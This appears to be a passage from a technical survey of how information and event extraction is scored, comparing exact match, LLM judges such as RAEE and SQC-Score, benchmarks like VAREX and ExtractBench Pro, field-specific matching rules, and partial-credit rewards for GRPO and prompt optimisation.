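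### How RAEE scores an extraction

The most complete example is RAEE, a scoring method for event extraction. *Beyond Exact Match* by Lu, Mao and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) introduced it; Dwivedi and Soni's paper shares that title but is a different work. An event has a trigger, the word that signals it, and arguments, which are the slot values for roles such as attacker or place.

The judge works in two passes. In the first it marks each output as correct or incorrect, and in the second it marks each gold answer as recovered or missed. The scores follow directly:

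precision = outputs judged correct / all outputs

recall = gold answers judged recovered / all gold answers

The two passes can give different scores. In one of the paper's sample texts, someone says that combat training prepares you "to kill people". The annotators marked only the killer, "you", and a system returned only the victim, "people". The output fits the text, so under RAEE's rules precision should be 1, while recall is 0 because the system missed the annotated answer. Exact match gives 0 for both. RAEE can therefore credit a valid answer that the annotators left out, but the system still loses recall for missing one they marked.

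The prompt includes written criteria for the doubtful cases. By default, the judge accepts:

- an output with the right core word but missing modifiers
- a pronoun that refers to the right person or thing
- an output that is more reasonable than the gold answer.

It rejects an output if a more accurate role was available, and a trigger if the event didn't really happen. Researchers can reverse any of these settings. They would have to reverse the first to match the TAC assessors, who marked "Obama" as inexact when the document gave the full name. Taken literally, the first setting would also accept "refundable" for "not refundable".

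### From 52 points behind to 10

Lu and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge to rescore 14 models on 10 event datasets. Eight of the models were smaller ones fine-tuned on the datasets, and six were prompted large language models. They tested the large models on a sample from all ten datasets. The table gives F1 for arguments on that sample, with the two best fine-tuned models for comparison.

| Model | Exact match | RAEE |
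|---|---|---|
| PAIE (fine-tuned) | 67.8 | 87.9 |
| TagPrime-C (fine-tuned) | 65.6 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4o | 15.9 | 77.9 |
| Qwen2-70B | 17.0 | 73.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20.2 | 72.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.9 | 64.8 |

GPT-4o scored 52 points below PAIE under exact match and 10 points below it under RAEE. If RAEE is roughly right, then by the earlier formula exact match rejected about 80% of GPT-4o's correct arguments and 23% of PAIE's. All these models are now outdated, so the table shows how a scoring rule affected the scores of 2024 models but is little guide to how well a current model extracts events.

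The large models gained less on triggers, about 40 points on average compared with 55 on arguments. Lu and colleagues attribute this to length, since triggers in their data average 1.2 words and arguments 2.5, which leaves more places where two people might draw an argument's boundary differently. GPT-4o also remained 26 points behind the best fine-tuned model on triggers. The judge accepted 79% of the triggers GPT-4o returned but found only 53% of the gold triggers among them, so most of the remaining gap came from events GPT-4o missed.

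Fine-tuned models gained between 16 and 21 points on average. Those that generate their answers gained somewhat more than those that label words, which would make sense if models that label words copy the annotators' boundaries more closely.

Lu and colleagues also report that rankings changed. On triggers, the generative model DEGREE averaged 63.7 under exact match, behind the tagger OneIE at 69.0, but led by 84.3 to 83.7 under RAEE. This reversal depends on a single dataset of news with pictures, M2E2, where DEGREE was 11 points ahead. OneIE still led on five of the seven datasets and would have led on average without M2E2. On arguments, the best three fine-tuned models kept their order on average.

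### Checking the judge against people

To validate RAEE, three annotators marked 800 items using the same prompts as the judges. The table shows how often each method agreed with them, in percent.

| Method | Triggers, precision | Triggers, recall | Arguments, precision | Arguments, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with one another | 89.1 | 96.9 | 93.6 | 97.0 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 78.3 | 86.9 | 84.6 | 83.7 |
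| DeepSeek-R1 as judge | 77.5 | 86.9 | 79.7 | 93.5 |
| Text similarity with a threshold | 50.7 | 84.8 | 63.8 | 75.8 |
| Exact match | 28.6 | 72.5 | 31.3 | 54.5 |

GPT-4o agreed with people much more often than exact match did, but 9 to 13 points less often than people agreed with one another. Other judges did worse. On recall for triggers, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people only 51.5% of the time, less often than exact match did. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were also slightly below exact match on that measure.

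The bottom row understates how often exact match agrees with people. Lu and colleagues left out the items that exact match had marked correct, so it rejects every item in this sample and agrees with people only on the items they also reject. Its agreement would be higher on a system's full output. For example, PAIE's arguments had an average exact-match precision of 69.5%. If people accept all the arguments that match exactly and reject 31.3% of the rest, exact match agrees with them on about 79% of PAIE's outputs.

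The same row contains some of the best evidence against exact match, though. An agreement of 31.3% means that people accepted about 69% of the arguments that exact match had rejected. That figure is independent of any model's judgement, but the annotators followed the same lenient rules as the judge, so it still depends on those rules. Their agreement with GPT-4o shows that both applied the rules in much the same way, but it can't show that the rules suit a particular use.

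As a judge, GPT-4o disagreed with people on about 15% of the arguments that exact match rejects. Exact match rejects roughly 84% of GPT-4o's own arguments and 32% of PAIE's, so the judge's mistakes could move GPT-4o's score by up to 13 points and PAIE's by up to 5. The real gap between the two systems would be about 18 points if all the mistakes were too lenient and about 2 if all were too strict, both far smaller than the 52-point gap under exact match. These are rough estimates that treat F1 as a simple proportion and assume the same error rate for both systems.

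GPT-4o was also judging its own answers. It trailed Claude 3 Opus by 4 points under exact match but led by 5 under its own judgement. Its answers may have been better but worded less like the annotators', though Lu and colleagues didn't rescore them with a second judge.

Some of the points that RAEE restores may have been lost through real failures to follow the datasets' rules. In the paper's opening example, the annotators marked "east on the Star Ferry terminal concourse" as a single direction. A system split it into a direction, "east", and a path, "on the Star Ferry terminal concourse", and RAEE accepted both. A human reader loses no information from the split, but a program that reads only the direction field would miss the concourse. PAIE had learned such conventions from the training data. The prompt for the large models specified "the argument span" but included none of the rules,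 so it is hard to count GPT-4o's violations against it. Adding eight worked examples left its exact-match score at about 16. Lu and colleagues suspect that examples from a few domains hurt its performance on the others. Exact match measured both extraction and imitation of the annotators' conventions, and this experiment doesn't show how GPT-4o would have scored with proper instructions.

### SQC-Score and the missing gold answers

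RAEE leaves the gold set as it is, but Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) add to it in *Evaluating Generative Language Models in Information Extraction as Subjective Question Correction*. Their SQC-Score imitates a teacher who marks an exam against a list of expected points but also gives credit for sensible answers that aren't on the list.

Fan and colleagues fine-tuned language models with 7 billion parameters to match outputs to gold answers, using 5,480 marked answers from Chinese school exams and 4,460 synthetic ones. The matcher pairs each output with at most one gold answer that means the same thing. A second model then estimates how strongly the source text supports each unmatched output, a task known as natural language inference. If this score is above a threshold, the output is added to the gold set and receives credit equal to the score.

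One of the paper's examples is a sentence in which Tung Chee-hwa, the chief executive of Hong Kong, echoes criticism by President Hu Jintao of China. The gold set has three relations, and the model returns four. One of the four matches, because "Hong Kong, place, China" means the same as "Hong Kong, country, China". The other three, such as Tung's Chinese nationality, have no counterpart in the gold set. If the second model gives each of them a support score of 0.9, total credit is 1 + 3 × 0.9 = 3.7, and the gold set grows from three answers to six:

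precision = 3.7 / 4 = 0.93

recall = 3.7 / 6 = 0.62

F1 is 0.74, compared with 0 under exact match. The system still missed two of the three relations that the annotators wanted, and its recall would have been 0.33 without the additions. Under SQC-Score, a system can raise its recall by adding facts that nobody asked for, which it can't do under RAEE. Rewarding such additions is reasonable for open-ended extraction but much less so for a form with fixed slots.

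The support test is also fairly loose. Fan and colleagues set the threshold so that 40% of the gold answers in the training data would fail it, and when they checked 200 outputs that passed, 20% were wrong.

Annotators compared the metrics by looking at a text, a model's output and the score from each metric, then choosing which score or scores seemed most reasonable.

| Metric | Triggers | Relations | Arguments |
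|---|---|---|---|
| SQC-Score (LLaMA-2) | 57.1% | 61.4% | 67.1% |
| Ordinary F1 | 50.0% | 55.5% | 62.7% |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 45.2% | 49.5% | 51.4% |
| BERTScore (embeddings) | 34.2% | 21.4% | 22.9% |

People preferred SQC-Score to ordinary F1, but only by 4 to 7 points. They preferred ordinary F1 to the judgments of a prompted GPT-3.5, so replacing string comparison with a language model does not necessarily improve scoring.

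Under SQC-Score, the small chat model LLaMA-2-Chat rose from 4.1 to 42.3 on relations, while the best trained system gained only 2.7 points, to 89.4. On arguments, the pattern was the opposite of RAEE's. LLaMA-2-Chat gained 11.8 points and the trained system gained 19.9, so the gap widened from 51 to 59 points. These early 7-billion-parameter models rarely found the right participants in any wording, so a fairer metric could not make up for their errors.

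### Saving the judge for the hard cases

A judge is unnecessary when a simple rule can decide whether two values match. The survey *Event Extraction in Large Language Model* (2025) lists several semantic alternatives to exact span matching besides RAEE, including *BEMEAE* (Fane, Uddin and colleagues, 2025), which starts with rules. It compares the text of two values regardless of position, removes articles and punctuation, and splits or joins lists at "and", so that "weapons and explosives" matches the two separate values. A person or a model compares meanings only after these steps. This is needed when, for example, the gold target of an airstrike is "the vehicles" and seven of the nine systems answer "convoy". The automatic matchers that Fane and colleagues tried for this comparison, including GPT-4, reached only fair agreement with people.

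*REGen* (Sharif, Gatto and colleagues, 2025) compares predicted and reference answers in three stages. Exact match accepts identical pairs, an embedding comparison then accepts pairs with a similarity above 0.85, and GPT-4o judges the rest. This takes 41.2% fewer model calls than having GPT-4o judge every pair. Averaged over six datasets, the language models being evaluated had an F1 of 41.1 under this method, compared with 17.2 under exact match alone.

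RAEE's six large models started from a similar level, 14.7, but rose to 69.4. The two studies used different models and partly different datasets, and some of Sharif and colleagues' texts only imply the answer. Sharif and colleagues also score more strictly, counting an output only if it matches a gold answer, whereas RAEE's precision includes valid answers that nobody annotated. Because of such differences, two studies with capable judges can differ by almost 30 points on what looks like the same question.

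Sharif and colleagues also measured how often each stage was wrong by checking 150 decisions per stage on each dataset. Exact match made no errors, the embedding stage was wrong in 1.6% of cases, and the judge was wrong in 10.8%. They subtracted both error rates from 100% to get their headline figure of 87.67% agreement with people. Pooling all 2,700 decisions gives 111 errors, or 96% agreement. A real system's agreement rate depends on how many of its outputs reach the judge, so neither figure gives that rate.

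The matches from each stage (exact, embedding and judge) are then discounted by that stage's error rate. For example, 40 matches from a judge that is wrong 11% of the time count as 35.6. The correction can only lower a score, because it doesn't add back correct answers that the judge rejected.

Of the 111 errors, 57 involved coreference, such as a name matched with the wrong pronoun, and 25 involved numbers or dates. The method accepted "14 mg" for "6 mg" and "20 April" for "18 April". Normalising doses and dates would prevent such mistakes and cost less than running a judge.

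### Judges of biomedical relations

Laskar, Jahan and colleagues (2025) report much worse results in *Improving Automatic Evaluation of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Biomedical Relation Extraction*. They tested eight inexpensive judges on three datasets of relations between drugs, diseases and drug targets. Only GPT-4o-mini exceeded 50% accuracy on any dataset, and its scores ranged from 48% to 59%.

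The judge had to read a whole response and count the correct relations and the total, and it passed only if both counts matched a person's. A judge that found five correct relations where the person found six failed the entire response, so the result doesn't mean that half of its verdicts were wrong. Laskar and colleagues were in effect scoring their judges by record-level exact match. RAEE avoids this problem by collecting separate verdicts on each item, which a program can add up.

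Judges were more accurate when the answers were in a structured format. The original responses were loosely formatted text, in which it is hard to tell where one relation ends. When Laskar and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write its answers in JSON instead, Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy as a judge of chemical and disease relations rose from 37% to 68%, and its typical error in the counts fell from 2.7 to 0.6. The best judge on each of the other two datasets gained 6 or 7 points. Most slot-filling systems already return named fields, so the JSON results are more relevant to them.

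Training the judge also helped. After fine-tuning on 500 human-marked responses from the chemical and disease data, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 62% to 76% on drug targets, compared with 72% for GPT-4o-mini. A team that has already paid people to mark one dataset could use those marks to train a judge for another.

Judges seem to do better on short answers to questions. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) compared the verdicts of three open models with human verdicts on answers drawn from a passage. Even the weakest model had a correlation of 0.65 with the human verdicts, higher than exact match or token F1. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses in general, found ten studies that reported Cohen's kappa between judges and experts, with values from 0.59 to 0.88 and a median of 0.78. Because agreement varies this much, a good result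 on one task is weak evidence that a judge will do well on another.

### Self-preference and visible decisions

Newer studies suggest that a judge doesn't necessarily favour its own answers. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) used Qwen3.6-Plus to judge answers from ten models, including itself. Two independent judges then marked all 16,800 answers again, and the study found no detectable self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges rate selections instead of written text, so that style couldn't reveal the source. Self-preference disappeared when the source was hidden. Scores rose when a label attributed a selection to the judge itself and fell when it named another model, whether or not the label was true.

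GPT-4o's judgement of its own events is less worrying because RAEE's prompts don't name the model that produced the outputs. But even with the name hidden, a model that misreads a sentence when it extracts a value may misread it the same way when it judges that value.

A judge may also be influenced by the decision it is supposed to check. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (Ravideshik and Kejriwal, 2026) examines the task of deciding whether entries in two databases refer to the same thing, which is similar to deciding whether an output matches a gold answer. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7 saw two entries with a system's verdict, "match" or "non-match", and rated how well justified it was. The study measured how often a correct verdict got a higher rating than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. The results ranged from 0.87 down to 0.12, so some judges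 mostly preferred the wrong verdicts. When the models decided without seeing a verdict, they separated matching from non-matching pairs almost perfectly on entries with distinctive names, and scored 0.93 to 0.95 on medical terms.

Most non-matching pairs in the second test were random and looked nothing alike, which made them easier to judge. Ravideshik and Kejriwal also found that reversing the displayed verdict moved the rating by more than 2 points out of 10 in 53% to 99% of pairs, and more often for stronger judges. A good judge should change its rating when a right verdict becomes a wrong one, so this alone doesn't prove bias, as they acknowledge. Still, for extraction it is safer to have the judge find the value in the text before comparing it with the output.

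### Cost and repeatability

Lu and colleagues compared the cost and time of judging one system's output on a dataset of about 1,170 items. GPT-4o cost $17.79 and took 12 minutes, DeepSeek-R1 cost $5.44 but took almost six hours, and human marking cost $255 and took 29 hours. String matching is practically free, which matters to a team that scores hundreds of versions of a prompt.

*SEOE* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to events of any type, with a benchmark of 4,423 documents that costs about $60 per system. Scoring only a random tenth of the documents reduces that cost, and the resulting scores differed from the full scores by about one point on average. In a check on 200 documents, GPT-4o as judge agreed with people 94.4% of the time, and people agreed with one another 95.3% of the time. But GPT-4o had also written more than half of the benchmark's gold answers, about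 15% of which were wrong by the researchers' own check, and the judge's high agreement with people doesn't correct for those errors.

Repeated runs of the same judge vary a little. Over three runs on RAEE's validation items, GPT-4o's agreement with people on argument recall had a standard deviation of 0.6 points with the written criteria and 2.6 points without them. The larger problem is that providers update and withdraw their models. Laskar and colleagues warn that a score from a closed model may be impossible to reproduce later, whereas anyone can still rerun a string comparison from 2003. They released 36,000 human and model judgements, so other researchers can at least check the verdicts after the models are withdrawn.

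## How current benchmarks and working systems score extraction

Several benchmarks published in 2026 normalise values and compare the resulting strings instead of using a model judge. They differ mainly in how they treat near misses. LlamaIndex's *ExtractBench*, for example, rewrites dates in one format, collapses spaces and then requires the strings to be equal. How much a strict rule lowers a model's score depends heavily on the task. More lenient scoring raises the best model's score by half a point on government forms, but raises GPT-5.1's by 19 points on events in military news.

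### Government forms in VAREX

For *VAREX*, Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues (2026) filled 1,777 American government forms with invented names, addresses and amounts, so they knew what each of the 21,084 scored fields contained without anyone transcribing the pages. Their main score is exact match after normalisation. They also report ANLS, which gives partial credit by edit distance.

| Model | Exact match | ANLS | Gain | Documents fully right |
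|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.0 | 98.5 | 0.5 | 82.8% |
| GPT-4o | 94.8 | 97.1 | 2.3 | 64.3% |
| MiniCPM-V4 (4B) | 67.9 | 69.8 | 1.9 | 23.6% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 65.3 | 75.0 | 9.7 | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-VL (2B) | 34.2 | 34.7 | 0.5 | 29.3% |

The average gain over 18 models was 2.4 points. Forms leave little room for differences in wording, because the model only has to copy a value typed on the page. The main exception is Gemma 3, whose large gain moved it ahead of MiniCPM. Barzelay and colleagues attribute that gain to formatting.

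Qwen3-VL had a different problem. It often found the right values but wrapped them in pieces of the schema, so they weren't where the scorer looked. ANLS can't correct for this because it only softens the comparison between two strings once the scorer has located both. On documents where Qwen followed the required format, it scored 91.5%. When the researchers changed the schemas to write out each nested definition in place instead of referring to a shared list, its score on the affected documents rose from 27.4% to 91.8%.

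For the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, faulty labels matter at least as much as near misses. Some labels were wrong because a language model had matched the blanks on each form to field names and sometimes confused two of them, such as city and state. Barzelay and colleagues audited a sample of Gemini's errors and estimated that annotation problems affected 0.5% to 0.7% of all scored fields, or roughly a quarter to a third of its errors. On 91 documents (5%), no model got every field right, and most of the top models' errors in a sample of these also came from the labels. The researchers advise caution about differences of a point or less between models that score above 95%.

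### Types before strings in RealDocBench

*RealDocBench* (Joshi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests systems that turn business documents, such as insurance forms and bills of lading, into text. A language model reads each system's text and answers 1,356 questions about the documents. Every field in an answer has a declared type, such as integer, date or yes/no, and the scorer compares values by type, so "$1,234" equals 1234. The scorer uses fuzzy matching only for longer multi-word strings, which need a similarity of at least 92 out of 100. Short strings must be equal after normalisation.

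This avoids most of the errors that fuzzy matching makes on short values, such as accepting "Blue Floor" for "Blue Door". It can still accept long strings that are wrong. Under the soft-matching formula used for GPT-4, "The deposit is refundable" scores 93 against "The deposit is not refundable" and would pass.

A question counts as right only if all its fields are right. There are nearly three fields per question on average.

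| System | Fields right | Questions fully right |
|---|---|---|
| Extend Performance v2 | 96.0% | 90.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 87.1% |
| AWS Textract | 70.7% | 54.0% |
| dots.ocr (two-stage) | 70.6% | 61.4% |

The last two systems get the same share of fields right, but dots.ocr gets 7 percentage points more of the questions right because its errors are concentrated in fewer questions. That makes it the better system for someone who needs complete answers. Extend made the benchmark and its own product scores highest, but it has released the data and the scorer so that others can check the results.

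### Fuzzy matching and a judge at the German central bank

The German central bank lends to banks against collateral and accepts a security only if its prospectus meets certain legal and financial criteria. A prospectus can run to hundreds of pages, often in both German and English. In *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses*, Hamotskyi, Gautam and Hänig (2026) used two open models to extract the relevant values and judge whether a prospectus meets six criteria.

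Hamotskyi and colleagues' scorer compares each extracted value with every passage marked for that field and keeps the highest similarity. It does this because the same fact may appear in several places, and annotators had marked only enough passages to settle each criterion. The value counts as a match if the highest similarity is above 80%. They measured similarity in two ways, with a fuzzy comparison of words and with a model judge that was given written instructions for each field.

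The judge's scores were equal to or higher than fuzzy matching's on every field except the principal amount, the only mainly numeric one. The judge could match "subordinated" with the German "nachrangig", or "in full" with "100% of the amount", even though the strings have little in common. Fuzzy matching scored higher on amounts because it accepts wrong ones. For example, it matches "USD 10.000,00" with "USD 100.000,00" (ten thousand and a hundred thousand in German notation) because the strings are about 96% similar.

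Like partial ratio, their fuzzy measure can miss a negation. It would match "nachrangig" (subordinated) with "nicht nachrangig" (not subordinated), although the bank rejects subordinated debt. The judge was also lenient, accepting "debt securities" for "bearer bond" because a bearer bond is a kind of debt security. Hamotskyi and colleagues spot-checked the judge but didn't measure its agreement with people. They found fuzzy matching surprisingly effective and would try it first on English text with one correct answer and no large numbers.

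They also scored the final decision on each security, which needs no similarity rule:

| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system based on a tagger (2023) | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Command-R | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

About one in ten securities that the new systems accepted was ineligible. The decision can also be right when an extracted value is wrong. The bank requires the principal amount to be fixed, whatever its size, so a model that reads 100,000 as 10,000 still reaches the right decision. For this reason, Hamotskyi and colleagues scored the values separately.

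### German statutory references

A statutory reference has to be exactly right. The German citation "§ 2 Abs. 1 Nr. 7 UrhG" refers to item 7 in a subsection of the copyright act, and changing "Nr. 7" to "Nr. 1" makes it refer to a different provision.

Darji, Heckelmann and colleagues (2026, *Bundesrecht*) wrote a conventional program that splits such citations into their parts without a language model. They tested it on 2,944 human-annotated citations, and for every part, its output matched the annotation exactly in at least 98.6% of them. A more lenient scoring rule could therefore add at most 1.4 points to the score for any part.

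Blanks inflate these scores. Only 29 values in the test set are letters, as in "Buchst. a", and the program's exact-match rate for letters is 99.7%. A program that never returned a letter would score at least 99.0%. When Darji and colleagues ignored the blanks and computed F1 over the values, letters scored 80.0% and the other parts between 96.6% and 99.6%. Some of the remaining errors come from differences in convention. The program got the sentence number wrong in 40 citations, but in 28 of these it had only added a number that the annotators left out, mainly in references to European and state law.

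Strict comparison works here because the program normalises the citations first. Courts write the same reference in up to 16 ways in the data, varying the spacing, punctuation and abbreviation. The program converted 99.0% of 84,477 variants to the expected standard form. Grouping citations by their standard form gave an F1 of 99.5%, compared with 0.4% for grouping by the raw string. Grouping by the raw string was bound to do badly because the test consisted of distinct spellings. The test also covered only simple references to a single provision.

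### Weighing errors in air traffic control

Exact-match scoring counts all errors equally, although a wrong radio frequency is usually less dangerous than a wrong altitude. In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) asked 40 air traffic controllers how serious it would be to miss or misread each kind of information. The researchers used the answers to assign a weight to each slot: 1.0 for the callsign (which identifies the aircraft), the runway and the altitude, 0.8 for the heading, 0.4 for the frequency and 0.2 for the name of the control unit.

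They then had models extract these slots from 500 instructions. A slot counts as recovered (m = 1) only if the model returns exactly the annotated span with the right label, and otherwise m = 0. For each action in the instruction, such as a turn or a climb, the main score combines the slots that belong to it:

AR-Geo = exp(sum of w × log(m + 0.00001) / sum of w)

This is a weighted geometric mean, which largely prevents several minor successes from making up for one serious miss, as they can in an ordinary weighted average. In one of the paper's examples, a controller tells an Air Malta flight to turn right to heading 240 and contact the tower on a given frequency. The weights add up to 2.4.

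| Value the model misses | Weighted average | AR-Geo |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Heading | 0.67 | 0.02 |

The small constant avoids taking the logarithm of zero, but it also determines how severe the penalty is. With a constant of 0.001, the score for the missed frequency would be 0.32 instead of 0.15. Chang and colleagues report that varying the constant over four orders of magnitude left their scores unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with the formula. The ranking of the models may well be stable, but the scores themselves depend on the constant.

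With no examples in the prompt, gpt-5.4 had an ordinary F1 of 0.737 and an AR-Geo of 0.541. It recovered every action and slot in 44.2% of instructions. Weighting the slots without the geometric mean raised its F1 slightly, to 0.768, so the drop comes from the geometric mean, which limits how much successes can offset failures. Controllers seem to judge in a similar way. Their acceptability ratings of 200 outputs correlated at 0.68 with AR-Geo, 0.59 with the weighted average and 0.44 with F1.

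A second test measures whether a model detects when a pilot repeats an instruction incorrectly. In one case the controller says "runway three one" and the pilot answers "runway one three". The strings "runway 31" and "runway 13" have an edit similarity of 0.78, but they refer to opposite ends of the same strip, because runway numbers give the compass direction in tens of degrees. A pilot who used the wrong end could meet other aircraft head-on. Swapping two digits in a callsign, such as BAW132 for BAW123, could send an instruction to the wrong aircraft.

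Requiring exact spans is harder to defend than requiring exact values. The annotators split "turn left heading two eight zero" into an action and a heading, but models often returned it as one piece, so the scorer recorded the heading as missing. Of 93 instructions with a numeric heading, gpt-5.4 kept the number in 86. Averaged over four models, strict recall for headings rose from 0.21 to 0.77 when the prompt included rules and worked examples, and much of that gain probably came from learning where the annotators split the phrase. A scorer that compared only the heading numbers and required them to be equal would still catch every wrong heading, and it would not report a dangerous omission when the model had kept the number.

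### Have newer models closed the gap?

In *ExtractBench Pro*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested models from the second half of 2026 on a harder successor to LlamaIndex's benchmark. The new benchmark has 100 synthetic documents averaging 1,441 values each, and the researchers favoured documents on which most of their trial systems had failed. The scorer normalises each value and accepts listed alternatives, but gives no partial credit.

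GPT-6 Astra, working as a coding agent, reached an F1 of 96.3% and got 59 documents entirely right. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 93.1% and got 61 right. There is no lenient score for comparison, but even if every remaining error were a matter of wording, a more lenient rule could add only 3.7 points for GPT-6 Astra and 6.9 for Claude Opus 5.5.

Many of the errors were real. In one document, a hotel's statement defines any company booking for 11 or more clients as "hosted", whatever form the company used, and the schema counts hosted bookings as "business-bought". A model that overlooks this rule labels a booking for 30 clients as a "gift", and the same oversight can make 27 of the 168 values wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that misreading such rules was a common cause of failure among the coding agents.

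Phrases from running text are another matter. *CMNIE* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese military news, reports exact and relaxed F1 for models that had seen no worked examples:

| Model | Event words: exact | Relaxed | Event details: exact | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 49.4 | 71.3 | 34.4 | 43.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.4 | 64.7 | 29.5 | 43.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.4 | 58.2 | 31.8 | 40.4 |
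| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.9 | 48.0 | 26.3 | 34.3 |

On event words, exact matching removes about a third of GPT-5.1's relaxed score but only a fifth of that of Qwen2.5 7B, a much smaller and older model. The more capable model's spans did not match the annotators' boundaries more closely. *CMNIE* defends exact spans because a shortened phrase may omit an equipment model or part of a location, which matters in a military record.

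Forcing a model to follow a format doesn't solve this problem either. Han and colleagues made models write valid JSON with only the permitted labels when extracting Japanese clinical terms. For seven of the nine models, this changed relaxed F1 by between −0.014 and +0.008. A schema can fix the names and structure of the fields, but not whether "severe" belongs to the symptom.

Strict scoring therefore lowers strong models' scores only slightly when the schema specifies the form of each value. For free-text phrases, the gap between strict and lenient scores was still wide for GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025. Scoring GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 both ways on such phrases would show whether the gap has narrowed since.

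### Matching the rule to the use

The right scoring rule for a field depends on who or what will use the value and how much harm a wrong value would do. *Evaluating Structured Information Extraction with Open Models* (2026) describes a high-risk public-sector task, extracting grades and course credits. The scorer ignores case, converts numbers to a common form and then requires the values to be equal. If the output has an extra column or lacks a required field, the whole table counts as a failure, which makes sense if another program has to load it.

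*Mind the Gap* (2026), which tests software for finding personal data, accepts a predicted span if it has the right label and overlaps the correct span at all, because it is unclear whether a span like "South Brandytown, PA" should include the state, and detection doesn't depend on the answer. The exact boundary does matter if a program then redacts the text, since a span one word too short leaves personal data visible, while one a word too long hides only slightly too much. For redaction, the scorer should accept the longer span and reject the shorter one.

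| Field | Who or what uses it | Effect of a wrong value | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway | Pilot | Possible collision | Equality after interpreting spoken numbers |
| Statutory reference | Program that looks up the law | Wrong provision | Equality of the standard form |
| Principal amount | Check that the amount is fixed | None, if the wrong amount is also fixed | Whether the decision is right |
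| Principal amount | Program that values the collateral | Loan too large or too small | Equality as a number |
| Home address | Program that blacks out text | Personal data stays visible | Full coverage, with extra words allowed |
| Reason for a complaint | Person who reads a summary | Usually a brief misunderstanding | Model judge or human marking |

The principal amount appears twice because the same value can need different rules for different uses.

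If a team knows how much an error in each field costs, it can compare systems by total cost instead of by number of errors. Suppose two systems each process 1,000 invoices. The first misreads 2 account numbers and 10 supplier names, and the second misreads 60 names but no account numbers. The first makes far fewer errors, but if a misspelled name costs $1 of a clerk's time and a payment to the wrong account costs $500, its errors cost $1,010 and the second's cost $60. The first system is cheaper only if a wrong payment costs less than $25.

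## Partial credit as a signal for improving a system

Scores also guide programs that improve an extraction system by choosing between prompts or adjusting a model's weights. These programs need a score that distinguishes bad outputs from worse ones.

Suppose one prompt gets four of the five slots right in every record, and another returns nothing. Record-level exact match gives both prompts 0, so it can't guide a search toward the first. Scoring by the fraction of correct slots gives 0.80 and 0, even if each slot must match exactly. Partial credit within a value matters when two outputs match on the same number of slots, including none, but differ in how close the remaining values are.

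The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, where a model writes several outputs for each text and training makes the better ones more likely. In GRPO, a widely used method, each output has an "advantage", which *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) defines as:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + a small constant)

If four outputs for the same text receive partial-credit rewards of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0, their advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, and training makes the first output more likely. Under record-level exact match, all four rewards and advantages are 0, so the model learns nothing from that text.

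How often this happens depends on the model's accuracy. If the model gets 1% of records entirely right, 92% of groups of eight outputs will contain no success, compared with fewer than 1% of groups if it gets 50% right. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) trains a model to rewrite search queries, and 18.34% of its groups earned no reward.

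A score used to improve a system must put outputs in the right order, but it doesn't have to be accurate as a percentage. It must also remain reliable when a search tries thousands of outputs and keeps whatever scores well. Manning's remark that many measures work acceptably until somebody optimises for them applies here.

### A graded score for nested records

*Object Aligner*, by Drchal, presents a scoring library of the same name, designed for prompt optimisation. A developer annotates the schema with a comparison rule for each field, and the library computes the score from the bottom up:

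- **Single values:** the rule can be equality, string similarity or, for numbers, 1 / (1 + difference), which gives 0.5 to a year that is off by one.
- **Lists:** the library pairs the items, using the Hungarian algorithm if order doesn't matter and a pairing that preserves order if it does. It adds up the similarities and divides by the number of pairs plus the unmatched items on both sides.
- **Named fields:** the score is a weighted average. If the date in a five-slot booking has a weight of 2 and the other slots 1, a wrong date reduces the score to 4/6, or 0.67, instead of 0.80.

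Some records contain arbitrary identifiers. In an organisation chart that lists mentors by number, the gold answer might number Alice 1 while the model numbers her 91. A literal comparison would mark every mentor wrong. The library instead matches people by their other fields, then translates the numbers. If two engineers are both called Dave, it uses their links to other people to tell them apart. It gives each person a label and repeatedly updates it from the labels of linked people, until the Dave whom Alice mentors has a different label from the Dave whom Carol mentors. When Drchal renumbered 100 invented charts, the library's score stayed at 1, while literal comparison averaged 0.738.

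The library also lists corrections, ranked by how much each would raise the score. The gain from a correction is the field's share of the total weight times the credit the field lost, so the gains add up to the whole shortfall. One sample chart scores 0.77. Fixing a wrong year would add 0.062, adding a missing intern 0.042 and correcting "closin" to "closing" 0.003. The remaining 0.124 comes from two agenda items in the wrong order, which the library counts as one item to remove and one to add.

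### The experiments with GEPA

Drchal used the library with GEPA, a prompt optimiser that keeps a pool of prompts and has a strong language model rewrite them after reading their outputs on a few examples. GPT-5 rewrote the prompts, and two Gemma 4 models of different sizes did the tasks. The starting prompts described little more than the output format. Drchal ran each setting ten times, scoring at most 600 or 800 outputs per run.

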